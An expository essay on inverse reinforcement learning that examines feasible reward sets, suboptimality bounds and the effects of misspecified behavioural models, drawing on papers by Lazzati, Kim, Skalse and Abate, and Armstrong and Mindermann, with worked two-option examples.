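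Suppose the demonstrator always waits and the analyst declares a loss between 0.2 and 0.5. The feasible rewards satisfy 0.2 ≤ x − 0.9y ≤ 0.5, which is about 13% of the square, and all of them make taking x now the better choice. An analyst who assumed optimality would have concluded from the same behaviour that waiting was at least as good, so the two feasible sets have no reward in common. This happens because the demonstrator faces only one decision, between two options, and always makes the same choice. If that choice is declared suboptimal, the other option must be better.

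Lazzati and colleagues also object to the yes-or-no character of feasible sets. In their example, someone who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup eats the muffin. Consider two candidate rewards:

- 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup
- 0 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup

Under the optimality model, both rewards are infeasible because each ranks the cake above the muffin, which the demonstrator chose. But the muffin is nearly optimal under one reward and far from optimal under the other. Lazzati and colleagues therefore score each reward by the demonstrator's loss under it, which is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. They call this score "(non)compatibility" because a higher number means a worse fit. The analyst accepts every reward whose score is at most a threshold Δ.

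For a demonstrator assumed to be optimal, the accepted set is the same as the feasible set under a suboptimality bound with ε = Δ, but ε is a claim about the demonstrator, while Δ is a tolerance the analyst chooses. When the assumption is a range from L to U, the score is the distance from the loss to that range, so a threshold of Δ widens the range by that amount at each end. Lazzati and colleagues sensibly suggest a larger threshold for an analyst who is unsure of L and U, but the analyst still has to decide how far off L and U might be.

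The score is practical because testing a reward requires estimating only the demonstrator's return under that reward and the highest achievable return. In environments with a suitable linear structure, the number of samples needed does not depend on L, U or the number of states, whereas learning the whole feasible set can require at least one sample per state. However, the method takes the range from L to U as given, so more data will not correct the range if it is wrong.

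A reward with a good score can still be unsafe to optimise. An agent that plans with the reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake will choose the cake. If the person in fact values the muffin at 1 and everything else at 0, that choice is worth nothing to them, even though the reward's score is only 0.01. Lazzati and colleagues themselves make the general point that observing one policy reveals nothing about how well other policies do under the true reward.

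### Several imperfect demonstrators and no optimal one

Linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, makes sets of this kind easy to search. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*, applied it to a single demonstrator and allowed some slack in the optimality condition. They added the slack to account for errors in estimating behaviour from data and to cover demonstrators who are only nearly optimal. One number therefore covers both problems, although only the estimation error shrinks as data accumulate.

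Kim and colleagues (2026) allow any number of demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. Each demonstrator k has a declared suboptimality bound εₖ, and the joint feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy every bound.

Their linear program describes each demonstrator by an occupancy dₖ(s, a), the share of discounted time that they spend taking action a in state s. These shares add up to one. What the demonstrator earns per step is then Σ dₖ(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in the reward. The best that anyone could earn is not linear in the reward, because it involves a maximum. To get around this, the program introduces an extra number v(s) for each state and requires

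v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every state and action. Any v that satisfies these inequalities is at least as large as the optimal value in every state, so it is a ceiling on what an agent can earn. A reward is feasible if and only if some v satisfies them and also

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − Σ dₖ(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ εₖ

for every demonstrator k, where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. If the ceiling is within εₖ of what demonstrator k earns, their loss cannot be more than εₖ. In the other direction, if all the losses are within their bounds, the optimal value function itself will serve as v. The factor 1 − γ converts a discounted total into an average per step. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues also require that the rewards be non-negative and sum to one over all state–action pairs.

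In the two-option example, keeping the square and ignoring this change of scale, a demonstrator who always waits, with a suboptimality bound of 0.5, leaves 73% of the square feasible. Adding a second demonstrator who always takes x now, with a bound of 0.2, restricts the rewards to −0.2 ≤ x − 0.9y ≤ 0.5, or about 33% of the square. The two imperfect demonstrators together therefore rule out most of the rewards, but the remaining band still includes rewards that favour either option.

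Adding a demonstrator shrinks the joint feasible set exactly when some reward still in the set would give the new demonstrator a loss above their declared bound. This can be hard to check, so Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition. Let α be the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state–action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and let N be the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's bound is below α/N.

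The proof uses a reward that assigns 1/N to each of the N state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and zero to all others. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, so it was feasible before the new demonstrator was added. A new demonstrator who spends a fraction α of their time on other pairs loses α/N under this reward. This loss exceeds their suboptimality bound, so the reward is no longer feasible. With 50 visited pairs and a new demonstrator who spends a fifth of their time elsewhere, the bound must be below 0.004 to rule out this reward.

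### What the recovery guarantees need

Shrinking the feasible set is only useful if it shrinks towards the right rewards. Kim and colleagues consider an optimal policy that nobody has demonstrated and compare the joint feasible set with the rewards that would make that policy optimal. They measure the mismatch by the largest loss the policy would suffer under any reward in the joint set.

One of the two guarantees relies on demonstrators who are close to optimal. For any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancies, the mismatch is at most the average of their bounds, with the same weights, plus the total difference between the averaged occupancy and the optimal one. For example, suppose there is one state, the optimal policy always takes action a, and a demonstrator with a bound of 0.1 takes action a 90% of the time and action b otherwise. The occupancies differ by 0.1 on each action,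 so the mismatch is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1.

The other guarantee is more surprising because it works even if every demonstrator is poor. Take a bad reward, meaning one under which the optimal policy loses more than some small amount δ. To exclude it, there must be a good reward, one that does make the optimal policy optimal, and a demonstrator k who together satisfy two conditions:

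- Under the good reward, demonstrator k's loss is within δ of their declared bound.
- Switching from the good reward to the bad one raises the optimal policy's earnings by more than it raises demonstrator k's.

Demonstrator k's loss under the bad reward is then the sum of three parts: the optimal policy's loss under the bad reward, which is more than δ; the increase in the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator from the good reward to the bad one, which is positive; and the demonstrator's loss under the good reward, which is at least εₖ − δ. The total is more than εₖ, so the bound excludes the bad reward. If this holds for every bad reward, the mismatch is at most δ.

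Both guarantees assume what Kim and colleagues call dataset consistency. They choose a target set of rewards, all of which make the optimal policy optimal, and assume that each demonstrator's loss actually stays within the declared bound under every reward in that set.

Generous bounds are likely to be consistent, but then no demonstrator's loss comes near its bound, so the guarantee for poor demonstrators does not apply. Tighter bounds exclude more rewards, possibly including the true one.

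The smallest consistent bound also depends heavily on the size of the target set. Suppose that taking x now is optimal, and the target set is every reward in the square with x ≥ 0.9y. A demonstrator who always waits would lose 1.9 under one of these rewards, so the smallest consistent bound is 1.9, which is vacuous. If the target set contains only the true reward, x = 0.9 and y = 0.3, a bound of 0.63 is enough, but the analyst would need to know the true reward to calculate it.

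### Comparison with likelihood methods

Kim and colleagues prove that two common alternatives can stay badly wrong in cases where their own guarantee gives a mismatch close to zero.

One alternative is a maximum-entropy method, which chooses the reward that makes all the demonstrations together most probable. A counterexample to this method has one state and two actions, a and b, with rewards between 0 and 1. A good demonstrator nearly always takes a, and several bad ones always take b. The bad demonstrators have a declared suboptimality bound of 1, which rules out no rewards in this range, so their data don't affect the feasible set. They do affect the maximum-entropy fit. If the good demonstrator takes a 90% of the time and β is 1 for everyone, a single bad demonstrator makes the fitted reward higher for b than for a, and three push it to its extreme, 0 for a and 1 for b.

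This is a weakness of the method, but the comparison depends on what each approach assumes about the demonstrators. The analyst correctly declares that the bad demonstrators might lose everything, while the likelihood method must treat them as noisy but tending to prefer better actions. Suppose the analyst makes a similar error and declares a bound of 0.1 for one of the bad demonstrators. Then a can be better than b by at most 0.1, so a true reward of 1 for a and 0 for b is no longer feasible.

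The other alternative learns from rankings of demonstrations. In an example with three actions, one demonstrator always takes the best action, two mediocre ones nearly always take the middle action, and a bad one always takes the worst. The ranking method is given three comparisons, in which the good demonstrator and both mediocre ones each beat the bad one. Two of these comparisons favour the middle action and only one favours the best, so the method gives all the reward to the middle action. The data omit the comparisons between the good demonstrator and the two mediocre ones. Adding them, with the good demonstrator ranked higher, makes the same method give all the reward to the best action. The feasible-set method, meanwhile, is given a bound of zero for the good demonstrator, which in effect identifies that demonstrator as optimal.

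### The experiments

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid where an agent has to reach one corner. Twenty portals offer shortcuts. Each demonstrator knows only some of them and otherwise walks the shortest way. They recorded 100 paths of 40 steps from each demonstrator and repeated the experiment on 20 random maps. Every demonstrator had a declared bound of 0.1, and the maximum-entropy method used β = 1 throughout.

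From the feasible set, they chose the reward that most separates the average demonstrator from a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. They then measured how suboptimal the truly optimal policy would be under that reward.

| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
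| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The bottom half of the table is more informative, because the twentieth demonstrator in the top half knows every portal and is therefore optimal. There, with twenty poor demonstrators who knew different things, the feasible-set method came close to a reward that makes the best policy optimal, while maximum entropy hardly improved.

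It is less clear how much of this success comes from the bounds. A demonstrator who knew one portal had the same bound, 0.1, as one who knew all twenty, so the bound did not measure skill. It is also very loose on the scale used in the theory. The grid has 2,000 state–action pairs, and a bound of 0.1 can exclude only rewards that put more than a tenth of their total on a single pair. The simple condition for shrinkage cannot hold either, because demonstrators start in all 400 states and the condition would therefore require a bound below 1/400.

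The result must therefore depend a good deal on the rule for choosing a reward. The rule tends to pick concentrated rewards, which are the ones the bounds can exclude. It also rules out constant rewards, a trivial answer that makes every policy optimal and would get the best possible score, zero, in this test.

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that take one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training on 2,000 problems, the model using the feasible-set method scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

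The baseline policy probably explains much of this gap. In this experiment, it was a solution with "unknown" in place of every tool. The feasible-set method rewards what the demonstrators do more often than the baseline, so their many "unknown" entries largely cancel and the correct calls stand out. The maximum-entropy method had no baseline and learned to favour "unknown" because it was common in the demonstrations. The result shows that knowing what bad behaviour looks like is very useful, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can supply a true bound.

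### Where epsilon comes from

Kim and colleagues' "model-free" method requires bounds on suboptimality instead of a theory of errors, but a bound that is too small excludes the true reward, as a wrong β would.

Finding ε directly means comparing what the demonstrator earns with the best possible, but that requires the reward the analyst is trying to learn. For example, a racing team might say that its test driver is never more than two seconds a lap slower than its champion. That bounds the loss only if lap time is all the drivers care about, and then little is left to infer. If they also care about safety or tyre wear, the two seconds bound only part of the loss. The analyst could instead measure the demonstrator's skill on tasks with known rewards and hope that it carries over, but a demonstrator who is still learning may have no stable skill level to measure.

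Kim and colleagues list the need for bounds as a limitation. If the bounds are unknown, they suggest starting with mild ones and gradually tightening them while monitoring validation performance and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. Validation helps if the analyst can already recognise good behaviour. Constraint violations are a poor indicator that the bounds are too tight, because a constant reward gives every demonstrator a loss of zero. The joint feasible set therefore never becomes empty, even if the analyst assumes every demonstrator is optimal and they all contradict each other.

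A bound on suboptimality also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles every loss without changing which policies are better, so "a loss of at most 0.5" is meaningful only if the scale is fixed. Lazzati and colleagues consider using a ratio instead, the demonstrator's total reward divided by the best possible. Doubling every reward doesn't change this ratio, but adding a constant does. Someone who eats a muffin worth 0 when they could have had a cake worth 1 achieves 0% of the optimum. If 9 is added to both values, they achieve 90%.

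Any reward that a positive bound excludes has a scaled-down copy that the bound allows, even though both rank all policies in the same order. For the demonstrator who always waits, a bound of 0.5 excluded the true reward x = 0.9, y = 0.3. But it allows half that reward, x = 0.45, y = 0.15, under which the loss is only 0.315.

Requiring rewards to sum to one does not prevent this. Averaging a reward with the constant reward, with weights of 10% and 90%, keeps the sum at one and the ranking of policies unchanged, but cuts every loss to a tenth. So if every declared bound is positive, the joint feasible set contains a reward for every ranking of policies that any reward can produce. Unless all policies are equally good under every reward, some of those rankings put the optimal policy below others, so the mismatch can be small but never zero. Exact recovery needs at least one bound of zero, which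 means declaring one of the demonstrators optimal.

Positive bounds can still limit how much is at stake when a feasible reward ranks policies wrongly. To exclude a wrong ranking altogether, the analyst must also know that the stakes are not tiny. Kim and colleagues offer one way to add this knowledge, by requiring one demonstrator to outperform another by at least a stated margin. In the two-option example, setting a margin between someone who always takes x and someone who always waits amounts to specifying which option is better. In larger problems, a few such comparisons could fix the scale without deciding every choice in advance, but the analyst would also need a source for the margins.

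## What a wrong behavioural model does to the inferred set

Under the optimality model or an upper bound on suboptimality, the feasible reward set is never empty, because the all-zero reward fits any behaviour. An analyst who wrongly assumes either model therefore cannot detect the mistake by finding that no reward fits the demonstrator's behaviour.

Even if the analyst excludes rewards under which all policies earn the same, only a demonstrator who takes every action in every reachable state at least occasionally can refute optimality. If the demonstrator never takes some action in a reachable state, the analyst can assign that action a reward of −1 in that state and everything else 0. The demonstrator is then optimal, and some policies earn less than others. In the two-option example, a demonstrator refutes optimality exactly when they mix the options.

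If the suboptimality bound is positive, the analyst also has to exclude rewards with only a small gap between what the best and worst policies earn, because the analyst can otherwise shrink any reward until the demonstrator's loss is within the bound. Suppose one option must be better than the other by at least 0.5. Someone who decides by coin toss then loses at least 0.25 on average, which rules out a bound of 0.2. Always waiting is still compatible with every bound, because waiting may be the better option.

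The Boltzmann model is easier to refute. No finite β fits a demonstrator who never takes one of the available actions, and limits on the size of rewards rule out more behaviour. Inside the square, the two options differ in value by at most 1.9, so with β = 1 a demonstrator should choose neither option more than about 87% of the time. If someone waits 95% of the time, at least one of these assumptions is wrong. But anyone who waits between 13% and 87% of the time fits the model, however they actually choose.

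### A wrong discount factor

A behavioural model can fit the demonstrations and still exclude the true reward from the inferred set. Suppose the true reward in the two-option example is x = 0.5, y = 0.8, and the demonstrator is optimal but impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5. Waiting for y is worth 0.4 to them, so they take x. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that x ≥ 0.9y, which excludes the true reward because 0.9y is 0.72.

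The inferred set covers half the square, as it would with the right discount factor, so its size doesn't reveal the error. But if someone now offers both rewards immediately, the demonstrator will choose y, while 97.5% of the reward functions in the inferred set rank x higher.

How often this goes wrong depends on the size of the error and on how thin the set is. The table below covers every possible true reward in the square, for an analyst who assumes 0.9 throughout. The middle column is for an optimal demonstrator whom the analyst takes to be optimal. The last column is for a Boltzmann demonstrator whose β the analyst knows, and gives the average difference between the true x and the x the analyst would infer for the same y.

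| True discount factor | Share of rewards that the optimality set wrongly excludes | Average error in x under the Boltzmann model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.25% | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 0 | 22.5% | 0.45 |

The Boltzmann set excludes the true reward almost every time, even in the top row. With β = 1, the impatient demonstrator above takes x 52.5% of the time, from which the analyst infers 0.9y − x = −0.1. The true reward satisfies 0.5y − x = −0.1. Both equations can hold only if y = 0, and the same is true for any error in the discount factor. A small error leaves the true reward close to the inferred line but still outside the set.

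A demonstrator who is optimal for a discount factor of 0.5 loses at most 0.4 when judged with a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward therefore always stays in the set under a looser model, which only requires the demonstrator to be within 0.4 of optimal. For a demonstrator who always makes the same choice, loosening the model enlarges the set from 50% to 69% of the square.

A mistake about the environment can have the same effect. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9 and they know that the later reward arrives only five times in nine, but the analyst thinks it always arrives. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 5/9 × y, which is 0.5y, so every number in the 0.5 row still applies. The analyst can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. Someone who doesn't know that they can wait will take x under any reward. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 paper by Freedman, Shah and Dragan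 in which mistakes about the available options are sometimes catastrophic.

### What counts as robust

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalised how much error an analyst can tolerate. As before, the demonstrator follows a rule g, the analyst assumes a rule f, and each rule maps a reward to one policy. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if, for any true reward, every reward the analyst could infer is equivalent to it.

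The definition also requires that the two rules differ and that f can explain any policy g can produce. Finally, the analyst must recover a reward equivalent to the true one when there is no misspecification. Without this last requirement, f could satisfy the definition only because g never produces a policy that f assigns to non-equivalent rewards.

Two rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, which is enough for an agent that will optimise perfectly in the same environment. A stronger standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters for an agent that can only improve on its current policy.

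Neither standard tests whether the feasible set contains the true reward, which is a separate question for anyone who reports sets. If an optimal demonstrator always waits and the analyst knows the discount factor, the set x ≤ 0.9y contains the true reward, but it also contains rewards under which both options are equally good, so it fails even the weaker standard. If a Boltzmann demonstrator has β = 2 and the analyst assumes β = 1, the analyst infers rewards with twice the true difference between the options. The inferred set therefore excludes the true reward, but every reward in it ranks the policies correctly.

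Skalse and Abate prove that, under these two standards, robustness does not depend on the rule for choosing one reward from the set. If one selection rule always yields equivalent rewards with and without the misspecification, so does every other rule.

Most of their theorems come from one lemma. Suppose that the analyst's model f, when correct, leads to a reward equivalent to the demonstrator's own. Then f is robust to misspecification with the demonstrator's true model g exactly when, for every reward, g produces the behaviour that f predicts for some equivalent reward. The analyst can therefore find every error that f tolerates by listing the changes to a reward that preserve equivalence and working out how each would affect the behaviour that f predicts.

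### Measuring the error

A reward that gets one minor comparison wrong fails the equivalence test, just as one that gets every comparison backwards does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore repeated the analysis using a distance between rewards.

Euclidean distance does not reflect how differently two rewards rank policies. In the two-option example, the rewards (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are only 0.02 apart but favour opposite options, whereas (0.1, 0) and (1, 0) are 0.9 apart but rank all policies identically.

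They use the STARC distance instead, short for "standardised reward comparison". To compute it for two rewards:

1. Remove everything that cannot affect the ranking of policies. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and by moving reward between possible next states, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide that reward by its length, so that doubling every reward changes nothing. If the length is zero, leave it as it is.
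3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In the earlier example with actions a, b and c, shaping can only add a constant, so we subtract each reward vector's average and then divide the result by its length. The distance between (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) is then 0.42, and between (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) it is 0.82, although a is the best action under all three.

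A distance of 0.5 is a useful benchmark because the all-zero reward is that far from every reward that ranks some policies above others. An analyst who ignored the demonstrator and always chose the all-zero reward would never have an error above 0.5.

An agent that switches policies because the inferred reward ranks the new one at least as high may do worse under the true reward. Skalse and Abate measure this loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, and prove that the largest possible loss is small if and only if the STARC distance is small.

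### Assuming an optimal demonstrator

The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. If the inferred reward must rank policies correctly, the model fails even when the demonstrator is optimal, because optimal behaviour rarely reveals that ranking.

The model also fails under the weaker standard. Here Skalse and Abate use the most favourable version of the model, which assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Under this assumption, the demonstrator's actions identify the optimal policies exactly. If those actions differ from the prediction for the demonstrator's true reward, they therefore match the prediction for a reward with different optimal policies, and the analyst infers that reward instead.

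Suppose actions a and b are both optimal, but the demonstrator always takes a out of habit. The analyst concludes that b is worse. The looser definition of feasibility would keep the true reward in the set, but that set doesn't identify the optimal policies even when the behavioural model is right.

### Assuming a noisy demonstrator

Under the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, assuming the wrong noise parameter rescales the inferred rewards but doesn't change how they rank policies. Of the reward changes that preserve this ranking, only multiplying the reward by a positive constant affects what these models predict, and it has exactly the same effect on behaviour as changing the noise parameter. Doubling the reward is equivalent to doubling β in the Boltzmann model, or to halving the weight on entropy in the maximum-causal-entropy model.

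By the lemma, an error in the noise parameter β is the only misspecification under which the analyst still recovers the right ranking. The error can be of any size and can even depend on the demonstrator's reward, so the ranking is still right if people with more at stake are also more careful.

Assuming the wrong β does harm if people are more careful in some situations than in others. Suppose each episode starts in one of two states, with equal probability, and ends after one choice between a good and a bad action. The bad action costs 1 in state A and 0.5 in state B. The demonstrator has β = 1 in state A and concentrates harder in state B, where β = 4. The log-odds of choosing well are then 1 in A and 2 in B. An analyst who assumes β = 1 everywhere infers that a mistake costs 1 in A and 2 in B, and so prefers a policy that always errs in A to one that always errs in B. Under the true reward,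 the second policy is better. The analyst still identifies the best action in each state, as the Boltzmann model allows whenever the demonstrator's most likely actions are the best ones.

This slack in the scale extends beyond the two standard models. Skalse and Abate show that if a model's predictions change continuously with the reward and never depend on its scale, the model must predict the same policy for every reward. As any reward shrinks towards zero, the predicted policy must stay the same while also approaching the policy for the zero reward, so the two policies are equal. A useful continuous model therefore has to respond to scale for some rewards, and errors in that response often don't harm the ranking.

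### Small errors in the discount factor or the environment

All three standard models fail if the analyst's discount factor is even slightly wrong, provided the demonstrator's actions have some effect on which state comes next. Skalse and Abate prove this for both equivalence standards. They also prove that no STARC distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, so in the worst case the analyst does no better than by inferring a reward of zero everywhere.

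Potential shaping is guaranteed to leave behaviour unchanged only at the discount factor it was built for. Suppose the demonstrator can decline an offer and receive 1, or accept it and receive nothing now or later. Under a second reward, declining still gives 1, but accepting gives 180 now and −200 at the next step, like a loan. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loan is worth 180 − 180 = 0, so the demonstrator behaves the same way under both rewards. With 0.89, it is worth 180 − 178 = 2, which is better than declining.

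Now suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9 and the analyst's is 0.89. Checking whether the inferred reward ranks policies correctly requires choosing a discount factor for the comparison, which can match at most one of these two.

If the comparison uses the demonstrator's discount factor of 0.9, the inferred set is too varied. Suppose the true reward for accepting is zero, both now and later. The set then includes a reward function under which accepting yields −178 now and 200 at the next step, because the discounted total is zero at 0.89. At 0.9 the total is 2, so an agent that plans with this reward function will accept when it should decline.

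If the comparison uses the analyst's 0.89, the data cannot determine the ranking. The demonstrator acts identically whether accepting brings nothing or is a loan of 180 with 200 to repay, but these two cases rank the options differently at 0.89, so whatever the analyst infers is wrong for one of them. This is worse for anyone who relies on the set as a warning, because under a noisy model every reward in the analyst's set ranks the policies the same way at 0.89, which makes the ranking look settled.

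The argument for errors in the transition probabilities has the same structure, but Skalse and Abate use a different kind of ambiguity. They describe a grid that wraps around at the edges, on which an agent can step up, down, left or right. In the slippery version, a step to the right moves the agent right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work likewise. Here are two rewards for such a grid:

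- Moving straight right earns 3, moving straight left earns −3, and all other moves earn 0.
- Moving straight right earns −3, moving straight left earns 3, diagonal moves to the right earn 3, diagonal moves to the left earn −3, and straight moves up or down earn 0.

On the slippery grid, choosing "right" earns 1 on average under either reward, choosing "left" earns −1, and choosing "up" or "down" earns 0, so no behaviour there can distinguish the two rewards. On a grid that isn't slippery, going right is better under one reward and going left is better under the other.

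This example needs a reward that depends on the next state. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if rewards depend only on the state and the action, as in the formulas for the feasible set, their theorem about transition probabilities no longer applies as stated. For the standard models this restriction helps little, because shaping also depends on the transition probabilities. In the loan example, let the discount factor be 0.9 for everyone, but let the borrower have a 1% chance of never having to repay. The loan is then worth 180 − 178.2 = 1.8, so accepting is again better than declining.

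### Small changes in the policy

The last group of theorems concerns errors that the analyst might describe only by their effect on the predicted policy. Suppose that, for every reward, the demonstrator's policy is within a small distance δ of the one the model predicts. Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward must then be within some distance ε of the true reward.

If the demonstrator's policy is always within δ of the one the model predicts, the inferred reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the true reward if, and only if, rewards more than ε apart always lead to policies more than δ apart under the model. To see why this condition is necessary, suppose two rewards are more than ε apart but lead to policies within δ of each other. A demonstrator could behave as the model predicts, except with the policies for these two rewards swapped. This demonstrator would always be within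 δ of the model, but the analyst would mistake one reward for the other.

No continuous model meets the condition for any ε below 1. Any reward that ranks some policies differently is at STARC distance 1 from its negative, which ranks them in the opposite order. Scaling both rewards towards zero leaves this distance unchanged, because STARC distance ignores scale, but makes both predicted policies approach the policy for the zero reward. For a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 in the two-option example, an advantage of 0.02 for taking x now gives a 50.5% probability of taking it, and the same advantage for waiting gives 49.5%, so a shift of one percentage point is enough to reverse the analyst's conclusion.

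Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice. They also prove that excluding rewards below a certain size isn't enough to solve the problem, because a large reward can still leave the demonstrator's options almost equal in value. For example, the rewards (x, y) = (0.91, 1) and (0.89, 1) are both large, but x is 0.01 more than 0.9y in the first and 0.01 less in the second.

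Requiring a minimum difference between the options works better. If one option must be better by at least 0.5, a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 chooses it at least 62% of the time. Policies for rewards that favour different options then differ by more than 24 percentage points in how often they choose each option, so a smaller disturbance cannot turn one into the other.

### How much the worst cases matter

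These are all worst-case results, but the theorems about discount factors and transition probabilities apply to every demonstrator. Skalse and Abate show that for every true reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour but ranks policies very differently once the discount factor or the environment changes. An analyst therefore can't avoid the problem by assuming that the demonstrator is typical.

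An analyst can, however, assume that the misleading rewards are unlikely. In the loan example, the misleading reward includes a gain of 180 and a loss of 200 that nearly cancel, while the remaining stakes are about 1. Skalse and Abate point out that if the analyst considers only rewards that attach to a single transition, shaping can't turn one into another, and the theorem about discount factors no longer applies. But the true reward must also have this form, which would be a strange assumption about people, since loans, investments and exercise all involve a cost and a benefit at different times.

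A milder restriction, limiting the size of rewards and setting a minimum on the stakes, is enough to make small errors harmless under the two noisy models. With this restriction, rewards that rank policies very differently in a finite environment lead to policies that differ by at least some fixed amount. A small enough error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities changes the policy by less than this amount, so it can cause only a small error in the ranking. In the two-option example, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the value of waiting by at most 0.01, which can't reverse the order of options whose values differ by more.

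I think this is the right way to read the theorems, but "small enough" may mean very small when rewards are large and stakes are low. Assuming a discount factor of 0.9 for someone whose true one is 0.5 is not a small error in any case.

### Experiments

Experiments can show how large the errors tend to be for rewards other than the worst case. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with various biases in three environments. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, a wrong behavioural model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the error shrinks as the model gets closer to the truth. This is encouraging because, under the worst-case theorems, the error can stay large until the model is exactly right.

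Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, in *On the sensitivity of reward inference to misspecified human models* (2023), also studied how errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate object that Hong et al. measured the error by Euclidean distance, which can be small even when the ranking is reversed. They also object to the assumption that exactly one reward fits the data best, and to strong log-concavity, a condition that many of the results need. Roughly, this means the fit worsens quickly in every direction away from the best reward, so a small change in behaviour can't move the best reward far. The standard noisy models violate this condition unless the analyst restricts the rewards, because potential shaping changes the reward without changing the fit.

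A feasible set can exclude the true reward even when the estimates are accurate. In the top row of the discount table, the Boltzmann analyst estimates x with an average error of only 0.005, which would be an excellent result in an experiment on single estimates, but the feasible set excludes the true reward almost every time. To test feasible sets, an experimenter would have to record the set's size and how often it contains the true reward as the demonstrator moves away from the assumed model.

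Chan and colleagues found that, in all three of their environments, some types and amounts of irrationality led to better inferences than rational behaviour did, provided that the analyst modelled the irrationality correctly. They explain that this irrational behaviour depends more on the reward. For example, a short-sighted demonstrator may act differently under rewards that would all lead a rational one to act the same way.

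In the two-option example, suppose the analyst knows that y = 1 and that x is between 0 and 0.5. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 always waits for y, so the analyst learns nothing about x. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.25 takes x when x is above 0.25 and waits otherwise, so the analyst learns which half of the range x is in.

But the more informative model is also more dangerous to assume wrongly. When the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the demonstrator is short-sighted, the demonstrator may wait, which leaves every x feasible. If it takes x instead, no feasible reward can explain the choice, so the analyst discovers the mistake. When the analyst assumes 0.25 and the demonstrator is patient, the demonstrator always waits and the analyst concludes that x is at most 0.25. That conclusion is false for half of the possible values of x, and the analyst cannot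 detect the error from the behaviour.

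## The union over all possible behavioural models

An analyst who can't detect a wrong behavioural model may prefer not to choose one. The most cautious option is to assume nothing about how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions, and to keep every reward that could produce the observed policy under at least one behavioural model.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out which rewards remain feasible when any behavioural model is allowed. They call a behavioural model a planner if it maps each reward R to a single policy p(R). The planner contains all the demonstrator's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible if p(R) equals the observed policy π.

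### A planner that ignores its reward

Their first theorem has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, take the planner that returns π for every reward, including R. The second part just states what it means for p to be able to produce π. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but it shows that the union over all planners contains every reward and is therefore vacuous. The observed policy also rules out few planners, only those that couldn't produce it under any reward.

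If a family of models includes the planner that follows the observed policy π under every reward, the union of the models' feasible reward sets contains every reward, however carefully the other models were chosen. Banning planners that ignore the reward completely doesn't solve the problem, because for any reward R there is also a planner that follows π under R and acts optimally under every other reward.

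In the two-option example, a much less exotic family gets almost as far. Suppose the demonstrator waits 80% of the time and the analyst assumes the Boltzmann-rational model without knowing β. The feasible rewards for a given β satisfy 0.9y − x = ln 4 / β, so for almost any reward the analyst can find a β that fits:

| Reward (x, y) | 0.9y − x | β that fits |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 1.9 | 0.73 |
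| (0.5, 0.8) | 0.22 | 6.30 |
| (−0.5, −0.8) | −0.22 | −6.30 |
| (1, −1) | −1.9 | −0.73 |
| (0.9, 1) | 0 | none |

The positive values of β together cover every reward under which waiting is better, which is half the square. A negative β describes a demonstrator who tends to choose the worse option, and including negative values covers the other half. This leaves only the line x = 0.9y, where the options are equally good and a Boltzmann demonstrator would choose each half the time, whatever β is. Adding a planner that waits 80% of the time under every reward covers this line too, and so completes the square. The optimality model would also cover the line, because under it a demonstrator can mix tied options in any proportion.

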